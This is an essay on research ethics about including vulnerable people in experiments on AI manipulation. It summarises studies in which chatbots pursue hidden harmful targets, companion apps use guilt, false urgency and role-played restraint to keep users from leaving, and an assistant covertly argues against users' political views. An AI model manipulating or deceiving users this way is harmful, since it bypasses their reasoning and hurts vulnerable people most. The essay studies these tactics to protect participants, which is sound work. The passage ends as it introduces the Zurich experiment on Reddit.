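# Recruiting and protecting vulnerable participants in experiments on AI manipulation

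## What these experiments do and who is vulnerable in them

In an experiment on AI manipulation, people interact with an AI system instructed to influence them, and researchers measure how much their beliefs or choices change. Researchers run these experiments because people now take advice from chatbots on money, health and personal troubles, and because whoever controls a chatbot can give it aims that its users don't know about. Most participants are adults in reasonable health. Researchers usually exclude the people they expect to be harmed most (those who are distressed, cognitively impaired, young or isolated), so nobody knows much about how those people respond. Designing or judging a study that includes them requires understanding what manipulation is, how it does harm, and what "vulnerable" means in research ethics.

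### How a typical experiment runs

The experiment in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which had 233 participants, is a good template. Participants first filled in questionnaires on personality, self-esteem, social support and attitudes to AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one kind of decision, either purchases or emotional problems, and to one of three versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then widely used through ChatGPT. They told participants the study was about personalised AI help with decisions, which was true but incomplete.

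Participants then worked through three scenarios. Each described an imaginary user's situation, such as shopping for a fitness tracker or being in conflict with a close friend, and gave one good option and three harmful ones. The participant rated all four options on a ten-point scale, talked to the AI for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral version of the AI had instructions to help the user. The manipulative version had a hidden target among the harmful options and a points scheme that gave 100 points for moving the person to the target, 50 for moving them to another harmful option, and none for the good one. A third version had the same target plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. The study ended with a debriefing, in which researchers tell participants what was done and why, correct what they were led to believe, and offer help.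 In this study, the researchers revealed its purpose, explained the best option in each scenario, and gave a contact for support.

In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases after talking to the manipulative AI, compared with 12.8% after talking to the neutral one. For purchases, the results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%, while the abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%. Both pairs of figures show an effect in the same direction, but its exact size is unclear. The list of tactics added little to the rate of harmful switches.

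The neutral group's figures show why these experiments need a control group. People change their minds after any conversation, sometimes for the worse, so the effect of manipulation has to be measured as the difference between the groups. What that difference includes depends on the control. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind experiments in which the comparison group read static information cards, so the difference also includes any effect of talking to an AI at all.

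Suppose a research team runs a hypothetical study with the same design and recruits 300 lonely adults. Half of them, assigned at random, talk to a companion chatbot (one designed to act as a friend or partner) that has been instructed to stop them cancelling a paid subscription. The other half talk to a neutral chatbot that answers questions about the subscription without encouraging them to keep or cancel it. The team asks everyone before and after how likely they are to cancel, compares the two groups, and debriefs all participants. The decision resembles one in Sabour and colleagues' study, where one of the harmful purchases was a product with a low initial price and recurring fees. But Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental health condition or was undergoing treatment, whereas the hypothetical team recruits people because they are lonely.

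Because the sample includes only lonely adults, the team can learn whether the manipulation works on lonely people and how it affects them. To learn whether they are *easier* to manipulate than other people, the team would need a comparison group who are not lonely, or at least a wide enough spread of loneliness among the 300 participants.

### Manipulation, persuasion and deception

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning instead of giving them reasons or evidence. Writers differ on how it relates to persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does, and within it they distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion has open goals and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information so that this scrutiny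 never properly happens. They define deception as manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Sabour and colleagues reserve "persuasion" for open, argued influence and treat manipulation as its opposite. Readers therefore need to know which sense a writer means by calling an AI system "persuasive", because in the broad sense the system may have done nothing but present good evidence.

The invented chatbot could do any of these things. If it truthfully points out that a subscriber has used it every evening this month and will lose her saved conversations if she cancels, it gives her reasons. If it invents a price rise that takes effect tomorrow, it deceives her. If it says it will be heartbroken without her, it relies mainly on guilt and probably deceives her as well. If the team removed the cancel button, it would instead be studying coercion, the category in which Akbulut and colleagues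 place the forced restriction of someone's options.

They also distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm lies in the attempt itself, which treats a person's reasoning as an obstacle to get past. They hold that every act of manipulation does this harm, even if it fails. Outcome harm occurs only when manipulation changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against the person's interests.

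A participant can suffer process harm without making a worse choice. For example, a subscriber might feel wretched for an hour after hearing the chatbot's heartbroken plea, but cancel anyway. Another might stay because of the plea and benefit from the subscription, which is cheap. The chatbot has bypassed his reasoning, but it is hard to say that he is worse off. Participants can also make bad decisions without being manipulated, as when someone in the neutral group follows honest advice that turns out badly.

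The distinction between outcome harm and process harm matters for study design because the usual protections mainly address outcomes. Making the choice hypothetical, as Sabour and colleagues did, removes most of the danger that a participant ends up with a bad purchase, but the AI still manipulates a real person's guilt or fear. Researchers also can't count on participants to report the process harm. In the emotional scenarios, 86.4% of the people who talked to the manipulative AI found it helpful, almost the same share as in the neutral group (87.1%), and only 8.1% volunteered that they had noticed signs of an ulterior motive.

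### Four terms from research ethics

A committee called an ethics board, or in the United States an institutional review board (IRB), has to approve most research on people before it starts. AI researchers have been slow to seek this approval, or at least to report it. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) found that only about a quarter of the papers with original human data at two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023 mentioned independent ethical review.

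Much of what a board asks for depends on whether a study stays within minimal risk. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines this in *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) as expected harm or discomfort that is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"*, a page on CTSpedia, a reference site for clinical researchers, raises the question of whose daily life this means. The answer could decide whether the study of the 300 lonely adults counts as minimal risk. Companies plead with departing customers all the time, so a manipulative retention pitch might look like ordinary life. But if the standard is each participant's own life, researchers may expose people to more risk the worse their lives already are, which seems backwards.

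An adverse event is any unwelcome change in a participant's health or circumstances during a study, whatever its cause. If a participant has a panic attack in the second week, the team records it before asking whether the chatbot had anything to do with it. There is no single official definition. In its 2007 guidance, HHS applies the term to medical occurrences, including psychological harm, and treats social and economic harm separately. A study about subscriptions needs the wider definition given here, because participants can lose money.

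Ecological validity is how well behaviour in a study matches behaviour in ordinary life. Participants in Sabour and colleagues' study knew they were in an experiment and made choices for an imaginary user, with nothing at stake. The researchers list the artificial setting among the study's limitations. Someone deciding about her own money might resist manipulation more than these participants did, but she might resist less if she had been attached to an AI companion for six months.

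### Vulnerable groups or vulnerable situations

A vulnerable participant is someone more likely than most to be harmed by a study, or less able to protect their own interests in it. The older way to identify such people was to list groups. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, trace this practice to the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind the US rules, which named racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick and people living in institutions. They find at least three different reasons for including people on that list. Some may lack the capacity to consent, some are easier to coerce or exploit, and some face a greater risk of harm. The Belmont Report does not explain how these reasons are related.

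Critics call this the labelling approach and say it can be too narrow or too broad. When boards reduce vulnerability to the ability to give informed consent, they overlook other risks, because even a perfect consent form doesn't protect participants from a dangerous protocol or a researcher with a conflict of interest. If the list of vulnerable groups grows to include nearly everyone, the label no longer helps identify what a particular person needs. Labels also lead boards to exclude whole groups from research, so doctors know less about how to treat them. *Shared decision making in mental health* argues that a label meant to protect people with mental illness, who may each have different vulnerabilities or none, leaves them less protected because it leads to less research on them.

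The Argentine bioethicist Florencia Luna instead proposed thinking of vulnerability as layers. People can have many layers and lose them when circumstances change. In Just Emergencies' *Vulnerability as Layers* (2021), a podcast interview recorded before Argentina changed its abortion law in December 2020, Luna explains that a woman acquires a layer of vulnerability when she has an unwanted pregnancy in a country that forbids her to end it, not simply by being a woman. Luna treats each layer as a disposition that does harm only when triggered. For hospital staff in the pandemic, the trigger was missing protective equipment. Some layers also cascade, bringing others with them. The practical method is to identify the layers, assess how harmful and how probable each one is, look for triggers close at hand, and then remove or reduce what one can, starting with the worst.

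Rogers and colleagues also tie vulnerability to circumstances, but sort it into three kinds. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body, needs and feelings, and varies with things like age and health. Situational vulnerability comes from a person's circumstances, and may be brief or lasting. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abusive or unjust relationships, or from attempts to help that make matters worse. The inherent and situational kinds may be dispositional (a standing possibility) or occurrent (happening now). Luna admires this work but does not adopt their taxonomy, because she thinks that layers shift and that people who classify them tend to stop thinking about the case in front of them.

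This dispute matters less than it might seem for someone planning a manipulation study. The idea of a trigger is the most useful part, because in this kind of research the trigger is the chatbot's own script, which the team writes and can rewrite. The taxonomy is useful mainly for its pathogenic kind of vulnerability, since a study that gives lonely people a companion for a month and then takes it away could create the problem it was meant to examine. A more sceptical position is that "vulnerability" only flags worries about harm and consent that ethics already has words for. *The concept of ‘vulnerability’ in research ethics* sensibly replies that the term is worth having if boards would otherwise miss those worries.

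### Susceptibility and self-protection in four groups

The definition of a vulnerable participant has two parts, and a person may meet only one. Someone the AI can easily influence may still be fully able to decide whether to join the study and to recover from it afterwards. Other people are hard to influence but less able to make that decision or to recover. There is very little direct evidence on these four groups, so what follows is mostly reasoning about plausible mechanisms.

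**Distressed people** may accept whatever promises relief soonest, and a chatbot can link that relief to the choice it is instructed to promote. The closest evidence comes from Sabour and colleagues, who found that lower self-esteem was associated with harmful shifts in the purchase scenarios. This evidence is weak because it was one significant result among several traits, and the sample excluded anyone who reported a mental health condition. A person in acute distress may also sign up believing that the study is a form of treatment, and may find recovery harder if the debriefing reveals that the chatbot's sympathy was scripted. Difficulty understanding the study and susceptibility to manipulation do not always occur together. A woman whose depression is well controlled can understand the whole consent form and still give in to a guilt-laden plea, while a man in the first week of a bereavement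 may take in nothing about the study but be too withdrawn for any chatbot to influence.

**Cognitive impairment** can make participants easier to manipulate, most obviously through poor memory. Someone who forgets what the chatbot claimed ten minutes ago cannot notice when it contradicts itself. Poor memory can also undermine consent, if the person cannot remember the facts about the study long enough to weigh them. It can undermine recovery too, because the participant may forget the debriefing but keep the changed preference. But capacity to consent depends on the particular decision. A person with mild impairment may be quite able to decide about a short, clearly explained study and still be easy to mislead in a long conversation. Another may be unable to consent at all but hard to influence because their habits are settled.

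**Young people** have had less practice at recognising a sales pitch, particularly one that sounds like friendship. A child cannot legally consent, so researchers generally seek a parent's permission and the child's own agreement, known as assent. Susceptibility may not follow the legal age limit. A sixteen-year-old who has grown up with chatbots may see through a ploy that fools her father, whose permission the study requires. A young person's recovery depends a good deal on the adults around them, and researchers may not learn much about those adults in advance. *Layered vulnerability and researchers’ responsibilities*, which draws on research with Kenyan adolescents living with HIV, reports that some sources of both vulnerability and resilience became clear only once a study was under way.

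**Isolated people** are the group in the invented study, and the group for which susceptibility to manipulation and difficulty recovering from it differ most. If the chatbot provides most of a person's conversation, its expressions of disappointment carry more weight, and no friend is on hand to say that the plea sounds like a trick. Whether this makes lonely people more susceptible in practice is an open question. Sabour and colleagues measured social support, but their results section does not discuss it as a predictor of harmful shifts. There is somewhat more reason to worry about recovery. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day randomised trial in which participants were to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Emotional support from the AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction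 feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that the effect in its title develops over time. Neither result is specific to lonely people, but if both hold for them, a companion chatbot could reduce the human contact that a participant would need to recover from its influence.

Most lonely adults can understand and weigh the decision to consent as well as anyone, though some may join for the company and be reluctant to leave for the same reason. Nearly all of the 300 would probably pass a test of decision-making capacity, and the team would not learn from it which participants will find the chatbot's plea hard to refuse.

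## Deciding whether vulnerable people have to take part

The team could avoid this problem by recruiting adults who aren't lonely, but whether they are suitable depends on the research question. Almost any adults can help to show whether a guilt-laden plea stops people cancelling a subscription, but not whether it works better on someone who gets most of her conversation from the chatbot.

### The necessity test

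Before exposing vulnerable people to manipulation, researchers should be able to show that the question concerns this group in particular, that safer evidence cannot answer it, and that the answer could protect the group. Researchers who cannot show all three should recruit other people or drop the study.

The question concerns lonely people in particular only if there is a plausible reason why loneliness would change the result. It isn't enough that lonely people use companion chatbots and are easy to find there. The hypothetical team has such a reason, because a person with few friends has fewer chances to hear that the plea is a trick.

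Safer sources of evidence include experiments on less vulnerable adults, company records, interviews with people who have already tried to cancel, simulated users (AI models instructed to behave like people) and milder exposure, such as reading a transcript. The team can learn from interviews how a plea felt, but not how many people would have cancelled without it. Company records might contain that number if the company has tried different messages on different customers. The team should ask for these records before it builds its own manipulative chatbot.

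The last part of the test requires somebody who would act on the answer. For example, a regulator might be deciding whether to ban companion apps from using pleas that make users feel guilty, or to require a cancel button outside the conversation. If the regulator would do the same thing whatever the team found, the team would have manipulated lonely people without any benefit. It would be worse if the only likely user of the results were a company looking for better ways to keep users from leaving.

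This test is slightly stricter than the main international standard, the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024). The Declaration says that research with people in situations of particular vulnerability must respond to their health needs and priorities, and that they must stand to benefit from the results. Researchers should include them only if less vulnerable people cannot take their place, or if leaving them out would prolong or worsen their disadvantage. The second condition would let a team recruit lonely people because nobody has studied them, even if other adults could answer the question. That is reasonable for a drug trial, where participants may gain from the drug, but nobody gains from being manipulated, so a manipulation study should have to show that it needs this group. The Declaration also covers only medical research, so a study of subscriptions may fall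 outside it.

In 1998 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised the US government, took a stricter position on people with mental disorders. It recommended that ethics boards refuse any study that targets them if other people could take part instead. It also proposed a national panel to review studies that boards could not approve on their own. The panel could never approve a study that reasonable, competent people would decline to join. That limit usefully adds to the necessity test, because a study can need vulnerable participants and still be too unpleasant to ask of anyone.

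### The case for leaving them out

The main reason to exclude vulnerable people is to avoid harming them. A bereaved man, for example, loses nothing by staying out of a study that offers him no treatment, but if he joins, the team may try to make him choose badly. He may face the same manipulation anyway, from a company that will not debrief him or check on him afterwards. That supports including him only if the research helps to stop the company, because a researcher can't defend manipulating someone by pointing out that others already do it.

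A team has to justify manipulating participants even if the study leaves none of them worse off. PREPARED, a European research ethics project, asked for the 2024 Declaration to mention the risk of "being wronged" as well as the risk of harm, because researchers who deceive people can wrong them without harming them. Being wronged in this sense is close to the idea of process harm.

Another argument for exclusion is that people who find it hard to refuse a chatbot may also find it hard to refuse a researcher, and they have less information to base their decision on if the researcher hides the chatbot's aim. But most lonely adults can decide for themselves, so this is a reason to check each person's consent rather than exclude the whole group. Patricia Backlar, a member of the US commission, says in Relias Media's *Protect research subjects who have mental disorders* that researchers shouldn't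 target people with mental disorders for a study that doesn't need them, but don't necessarily have to turn away those who are capable of deciding and want to join.

The argument against including people is much stronger when they cannot consent. The World Medical Association allows researchers to include them only if the research is likely to benefit them personally or involves only minimal risk and burden. A manipulation study is unlikely to benefit them, so the manipulation would have to be very mild.

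### The case for including them

If researchers leave a group out, nobody has good evidence about how to protect it. This argument shaped the 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, which requires researchers to weigh the harms of exclusion against those of inclusion. The American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards* describes "impassioned and consistent feedback" that excluding vulnerable people by default had left enormous gaps in medical knowledge about some populations.

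The comparison with medicine is imperfect, though. When a drug trial excludes pregnant women, doctors have to guess the dose for pregnant patients who need the drug. Nobody needs to be manipulated, so a manipulation study is more like a test of a poison, and governments can ban a poison without first giving it to the people it would hurt most. If appeals to guilt harm adults with no obvious vulnerability, a regulator can prohibit them for everyone.

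That objection is good, but it fails if the plea barely affects robust adults and strongly affects lonely ones, because a regulator with results only from robust adults would see no need for a rule. It also fails when the question is which protections work. A notice that the company earns money when users stay might help most adults and do nothing for someone who regards the chatbot as a friend. If the invented team tested such a notice on lonely people, it could more easily show that its results could protect them than if it measured only how well the plea works.

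### What a screened sample can show

The experiment by Sabour and colleagues shows how much researchers can learn without vulnerable participants, and what they miss. The team recruited through posters on WeChat, a Chinese social media platform, and through Prolific, a British site for finding paid participants. They screened out people with health conditions because taking part might have caused them additional distress. Of the 326 people who registered, 72 left after the first questionnaires, and the final analysis covered 233. About 69% of these worked full time and 37% had a postgraduate education, so they were probably better off than most people as well as healthier.

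The table gives the share of decisions in each group that moved in each direction.

| | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: harmful shift | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: beneficial shift | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: harmful shift | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: beneficial shift | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

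The table uses the purchase figures from the results section where they differ from those in the abstract. The results-section figures match the supplementary table, where each group's four possible outcomes add up to 100%.

People who talked to the manipulative versions also missed out on good advice. The neutral version moved people towards the best purchase in almost a third of decisions, while the manipulative versions did so in about one in twenty. The results are a little weaker than they look, partly because a "harmful shift" includes a move from one harmful option to another, which may leave the person no worse off. The researchers' comparisons of these percentages also treat each person's three decisions as independent, which exaggerates their precision. A separate model that allows for repeated answers from the same person still finds a large effect.

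Lower self-esteem was linked to harmful purchases even in this screened sample. On a scale from −1 for a harmful shift to +1 for a beneficial one, each extra point of self-esteem was associated with a rise of 0.02, and talking to the manipulative version with a fall of 0.59. If the self-esteem estimate is right, a ten-point difference in self-esteem has about a third as large an association as the manipulation. But the result may well be a fluke, because one or two of the model's 27 estimates for personal and situational factors would be expected to be statistically significant by chance, and only the one for self-esteem was.

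The self-esteem result also combines all three groups, so it suggests that people with low self-esteem made worse changes whichever version they talked to, not that manipulation worked better on them. Social support, the measure closest to loneliness, had no clear relationship with shifts in either kind of decision.

The exact rates are also out of date. OpenAI (2026) scheduled GPT-4o, the model behind all three versions, for retirement from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Newer models may be better at manipulating people or less likely to do it.

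### How an average hides a small group

A team might hope to learn about vulnerable people by screening nobody out. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, and that manipulation raises harmful choices by 40 percentage points among them and by 10 points among everyone else. The average effect is then

0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 10 = 11.5 points.

If the team had excluded the vulnerable users, the expected result would have been 10 points. With 1,000 people in each of the manipulative and neutral groups, the margin of error on the average is about 4 points either way, so the team couldn't distinguish that result from the one with vulnerable users included, even though manipulation affects them four times as strongly as the others.

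Analysing the vulnerable users separately doesn't help much, because each arm contains only about 50 of them. The 95% interval for a difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, with n people in each arm, extends either side of the estimate by

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

With 50 people per arm and both proportions near one half, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the arms is about 20 percentage points. An estimate of 40 points would be compatible with a true effect of 20 or of 60. Sabour and colleagues had only about 40 people in each group. At the same 5% rate, each group would have contained about two vulnerable people even if they had screened nobody out.

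Recruiting vulnerable people directly requires far fewer participants than a general study. The invented study has 150 lonely adults in each arm, which would narrow the interval to about 11 points either way if the team recorded only whether people chose to cancel. A general study would need 3,000 participants per arm to include as many vulnerable people at the 5% rate, and it would manipulate about 2,850 other people. It would also expose just as many vulnerable people, without necessarily knowing who they were. So if a question passes the necessity test, a targeted study is usually the better choice, provided that a screening questionnaire can identify the group accurately.

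### Studies that deliberately provoke psychiatric symptoms

Psychiatric researchers have already argued about whether they may deliberately make vulnerable people worse for a short time. In symptom-provoking studies, they bring on symptoms of a mental illness, often with a drug, to learn about its biology. The bioethicist Franklin Miller was troubled by the idea of a doctor making a sick person feel worse, and raised the matter with Donald Rosenstein of the US National Institute of Mental Health. They published an ethical appraisal, *Psychiatric symptom-provoking studies* (1997), and Rosenstein presented their position to a US commission the following year in *Psychiatric Symptom Provoking Studies*.

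Rosenstein's main example shows why some of these studies need patients. Researchers take people who have recovered from depression on an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. They give them either a placebo or a drink that briefly lowers tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin, and neither the patients nor the researchers know who received which. The tryptophan-lowering drink is much more likely to bring symptoms back temporarily in these patients than in people who recovered on an antidepressant that works differently, which is evidence about how the drugs work. Healthy volunteers couldn't provide this evidence because they have no earlier symptoms that could return.

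Researchers can study other questions without patients. For example, they use the anaesthetic ketamine to produce symptoms like those of schizophrenia. *Association of Ketamine With Psychiatric Symptoms and Implications for Its Therapeutic Use*, which combines 36 studies that included 725 healthy participants, reports that ketamine produces these symptoms in healthy people as well as in patients. Someone who wants to study only the symptoms can therefore start with healthy volunteers.

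Rosenstein argued that the ethics of a study depend on how researchers run it. A study is easier to defend if participants can decide for themselves, know that it will probably distress them briefly and will not treat them, and receive close monitoring and follow-up. It is harder to defend if researchers recruit acutely ill people, present the study as beneficial and follow participants up poorly. Rosenstein also wanted researchers to look for the weakest provocation that produces a measurable effect, and to exclude people with a strong history of suicide or violence from high-risk studies unless there were compelling reasons to include them and added protection.

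Several commissioners were not persuaded. Eric Cassell objected that Rosenstein could promise only that symptoms would *probably* be brief, and said that ethical guidelines exist for the times when things go badly. David Cox compared a poorly designed provocation to hitting a car with a hammer to see how it runs, and wanted people outside the field to judge the science. Alta Charo said most research carries a possibility of harm, but these researchers intend to cause harm. Alexander Capron pointed out that having no reports of long-term harm means little unless somebody has looked for it, and Rosenstein conceded that these studies probably didn't routinely include long-term follow-up.

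Three years later, *Long term outcome of patients who receive ketamine during research* (2001) supplied some of the missing evidence. None of 30 patients had a serious adverse event in more than 90 ketamine sessions. The researchers followed 25 of them for an average of eight months and found no differences from 25 matched patients who had not received ketamine. This is reassuring, but 30 patients are too few to support the conclusion that ketamine "causes no adverse events". If one patient in ten were liable to a serious reaction, there would still be a 4% chance of seeing none among 30.

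The National Bioethics Advisory Commission asked ethics boards to scrutinize these studies more closely and called for a comprehensive outside review of them, but it did not recommend a ban. That seems a sensible precedent for research on manipulation. Charo's objection applies directly to such research, because the researchers want to see whether they can get participants to make a harmful choice.

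Manipulation studies are easier to defend than studies that provoke panic attacks or psychosis in that a chatbot's plea about a cheap subscription is much less frightening. They are harder to defend in other respects. Rosenstein thought that familiarity made symptoms less distressing, so that someone's 750th panic attack was easier to bear than the first. But a lonely participant may never have heard a chatbot plead with her, and the team may not be able to warn her without spoiling the experiment. A person having a panic attack also knows that something is wrong, while most of the people whom Sabour and colleagues manipulated found the AI helpful.

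### Including people in stages

A team can meet some of these objections by working up to the group of interest gradually. It starts with robust adults, moves on to people with mild symptoms, and includes the most vulnerable group last. After each stage, it decides whether to continue, change the study or stop. The team should write down in advance what would lead to each decision, and someone outside the team should help decide.

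In the invented study, the first stage might be a single conversation with each of 60 adults who have ordinary social lives. The team would measure how upset they were, whether they had recovered by the next day, and whether the debriefing had corrected any false beliefs. If the distress lasted or the debriefing failed, the team would rewrite the script and try again, or stop. The second stage might recruit mildly lonely people who still see a friend or relative every week, and the 300 lonely adults would come last. Sabour and colleagues' experiment could serve as part of a first stage, but they did not test whether the changes in people's preferences lasted, which is an important gap.

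Staging also lets an ethics board judge each study in light of the earlier ones. *IRB review of psychiatric medication discontinuation and symptom-provoking studies* (1999) recommends that boards review symptom-provoking studies in the context of the whole research programme. But a board that has approved two stages may find it hard to refuse the third, so it should apply the necessity test again at each stage.

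Early stages are better at detecting common problems than rare ones. Even if 5% of participants were liable to a serious reaction, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none among 60 people. A good result in robust adults also can't establish that lonely adults will be safe, since loneliness may be what makes the plea hurt.

For the same reason, the team shouldn't abandon the study just because the plea fails to change robust adults' minds. People with plenty of friends may ignore a chatbot's expressions of disappointment that would keep a lonely person subscribed. If the first stage is safe but the plea has no effect, the team can cautiously go on to mildly lonely people. If the plea affects them strongly enough for the regulator to ban it, the team no longer has a reason to try it on the 300.

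## Choosing how realistic the exposure should be

A team that includes vulnerable people in stages also has to decide what exposure each stage will involve. Exposure means a participant's contact with the manipulative AI or its output, and it varies in kind, intensity and length. Reading one guilt-laden message is a mild exposure, while talking every evening for two months to a chatbot that keeps producing such messages is severe and much closer to what companion app subscribers may experience. Because realism and risk tend to rise together, a team should look for the mildest exposure that can answer its question.

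### Simulated users and chat logs

The safest exposure involves no human participants. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) used GPT-4o to play the user on six companion apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye and the researchers recorded the app's reply. They collected 200 from each app. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from complaints that the user was leaving too soon to role-played physical restraint. The sixth app, Flourish, was designed for wellness and produced no manipulative replies.

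An audit like this can establish what a chatbot does and how often without upsetting anyone, but not how the replies affect a person, because a language model imitating a lonely user has no loneliness for the chatbot to exploit. The invented team could use simulated users to check that its own chatbot stays within its script before any participant uses it.

Researchers can also study past conversations, using logs that users donate or companies share. De Freitas and colleagues searched 20,810 conversations on Flourish and found a goodbye in 11.5% of them, compared with 23.2% of 2,650 conversations on Cleverbot, a much older chatbot. An app can only exploit a goodbye if the user says one, so these figures indicate how often the opportunity arises. Logs contain real troubles and real decisions, but researchers can't tell from them what the same person would have done if the chatbot had behaved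 differently, and people willing to donate their logs may be unusual. The main risk is to the privacy of users and of the friends and relatives they discuss.

### Reading transcripts and imagining scenarios

To study people's reactions, researchers can show them a conversation instead of having them take part in one. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, did this with 284 pairs, each made up of a parent and an adolescent aged 11 to 15. Each person read two chats of about 175 words in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot is affectionate and promises always to be there. In the other, it is supportive but points out that AI has no feelings.

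Of the 253 adolescents who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 66.8% preferred the affectionate chatbot and 13.8% the more detached one. Parents choosing for their child were more cautious, with 53.4% preferring the affectionate chatbot and 28.8% the detached one. Adolescents also rated the affectionate chatbot as emotionally closer (3.62 against 2.83 on a five-point scale) and more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.64). Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, but this is doubtful. Although the gap in helpfulness was not statistically significant, it was 0.41 points, larger than the gap in trust.

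The adolescents who preferred the affectionate chatbot were worse off in several ways than those who preferred the detached one. Their anxiety averaged 51.3 against 44.9, and the quality of their family relationships averaged 46.6 against 51.9, on scales with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. But only about 35 adolescents preferred the detached chatbot, so these comparisons are imprecise. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, no two groups differed significantly in social isolation, the measure closest to loneliness.

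These results concern appeal rather than manipulation, because the affectionate chatbot gave sensible advice and didn't try to get anything out of the student. Live use might strengthen the appeal, since an adolescent describing her own bad day has more reason to value being told that somebody cares. It might also weaken the appeal if she heard the same reassurance every evening. A third of the adolescents had received a mental health diagnosis at some point, so the study does show that researchers can include vulnerable young people when the exposure is this mild.

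De Freitas and colleagues used an imagined scenario to study manipulation. They recruited 1,186 American adults, of whom 1,137 passed the comprehension checks, and asked them to imagine using a fictional company's app. Participants read a short exchange in which a user says goodbye and the app replies with either a neutral message or one of five manipulative ones. They rated all five as more manipulative than the neutral message, but some bothered them much more than others.

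The researchers had already used the same five manipulative messages in live conversations with 1,161 other adults, so people's judgements can be compared with what a similar group did.

| Reply to the user's goodbye | Intention to stop using the app, imagined scenario (out of 100) | Average messages sent after the goodbye, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 45.6 | 0.23 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 43.0 | 3.60 |
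| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 47.9 | 0.98 |
| Demand for an answer | 60.2 | 1.46 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 70.0 | 0.93 |
| Role-played physical restraint | 73.8 | 1.59 |

The hint was the most effective message in live chat, yet people who imagined receiving it were no more inclined to quit the app than people who read the neutral message. A team that ran only the imagined version could have overlooked the most effective tactic. Someone can stay a minute longer out of curiosity without resenting the app, so asking people how they feel about a manipulative message is a poor way to find out whether it will work on them.

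Neither experiment provides evidence about lonely people in particular, because the researchers recruited from the general population and did not report how the effects varied with loneliness.

### Live conversations and weeks of use

In the live experiment, participants talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes. The researchers then had them send a goodbye, after which they could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. Those who stayed did not seem to be enjoying themselves. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the continued conversations, and in 75.4% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Some people kept typing out of curiosity or anger, and many did so to be polite to the chatbot.

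Guilt explained none of the effect, even when the chatbot pleaded that it needed the user. The researchers had expected this, because guilt usually depends on an established relationship. This is a problem for the hypothetical team, whose chatbot relies on guilt. A short chat with an unfamiliar chatbot may be safe, but it may not show how the plea affects someone who has a relationship with the chatbot.

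Live conversation can upset people in ways that a transcript might not. After one experiment with ordinary adults, a participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, where others who had taken part compared notes. One wrote that the chatbot reminded them of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if they left, and of another who had hit them. A single scripted line had brought back these memories of abuse, and the researchers describe learning of such reactions from Reddit.

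Many live experiments reduce the possible damage by using fictional stakes. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants discussed a fictional everyday situation with an AI that served a hidden incentive. The consent form warned them that it left out some details, and they received a full debriefing. With random assignment, this kind of study can show that a tactic changes what people say they would do, but not that they would do the same with their own rent money. It also doesn't prevent process harm.

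Some questions can only be studied over weeks of use, especially whether attachment to a chatbot makes its user easier to influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions for another eight weeks. In the stealth group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.

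The researchers expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the argument. After five weeks only a third had, so they added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and even then 40% never encountered it. A long study is realistic partly because it includes the days when nothing happens. It is also expensive, since the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. Lonely participants may also lose a companion when the study ends.

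Studying people who already use a companion avoids that danger. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, then surveyed them again about a year later. Those who stayed more involved with their chatbots reported less time with other people and lower well-being. But only 439 people answered the second survey. The researchers also didn't assign anyone to use a companion more or less, so they can't tell whether heavy use causes withdrawal or results from it.

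### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

In covert field exposure, people encounter the manipulation in their everyday lives without knowing they are in a study. Facebook faced an outcry in 2014 over an experiment that altered more than 689,000 users' feeds to influence their moods, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*. Researchers at the University of Zurich later did something similar with AI on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

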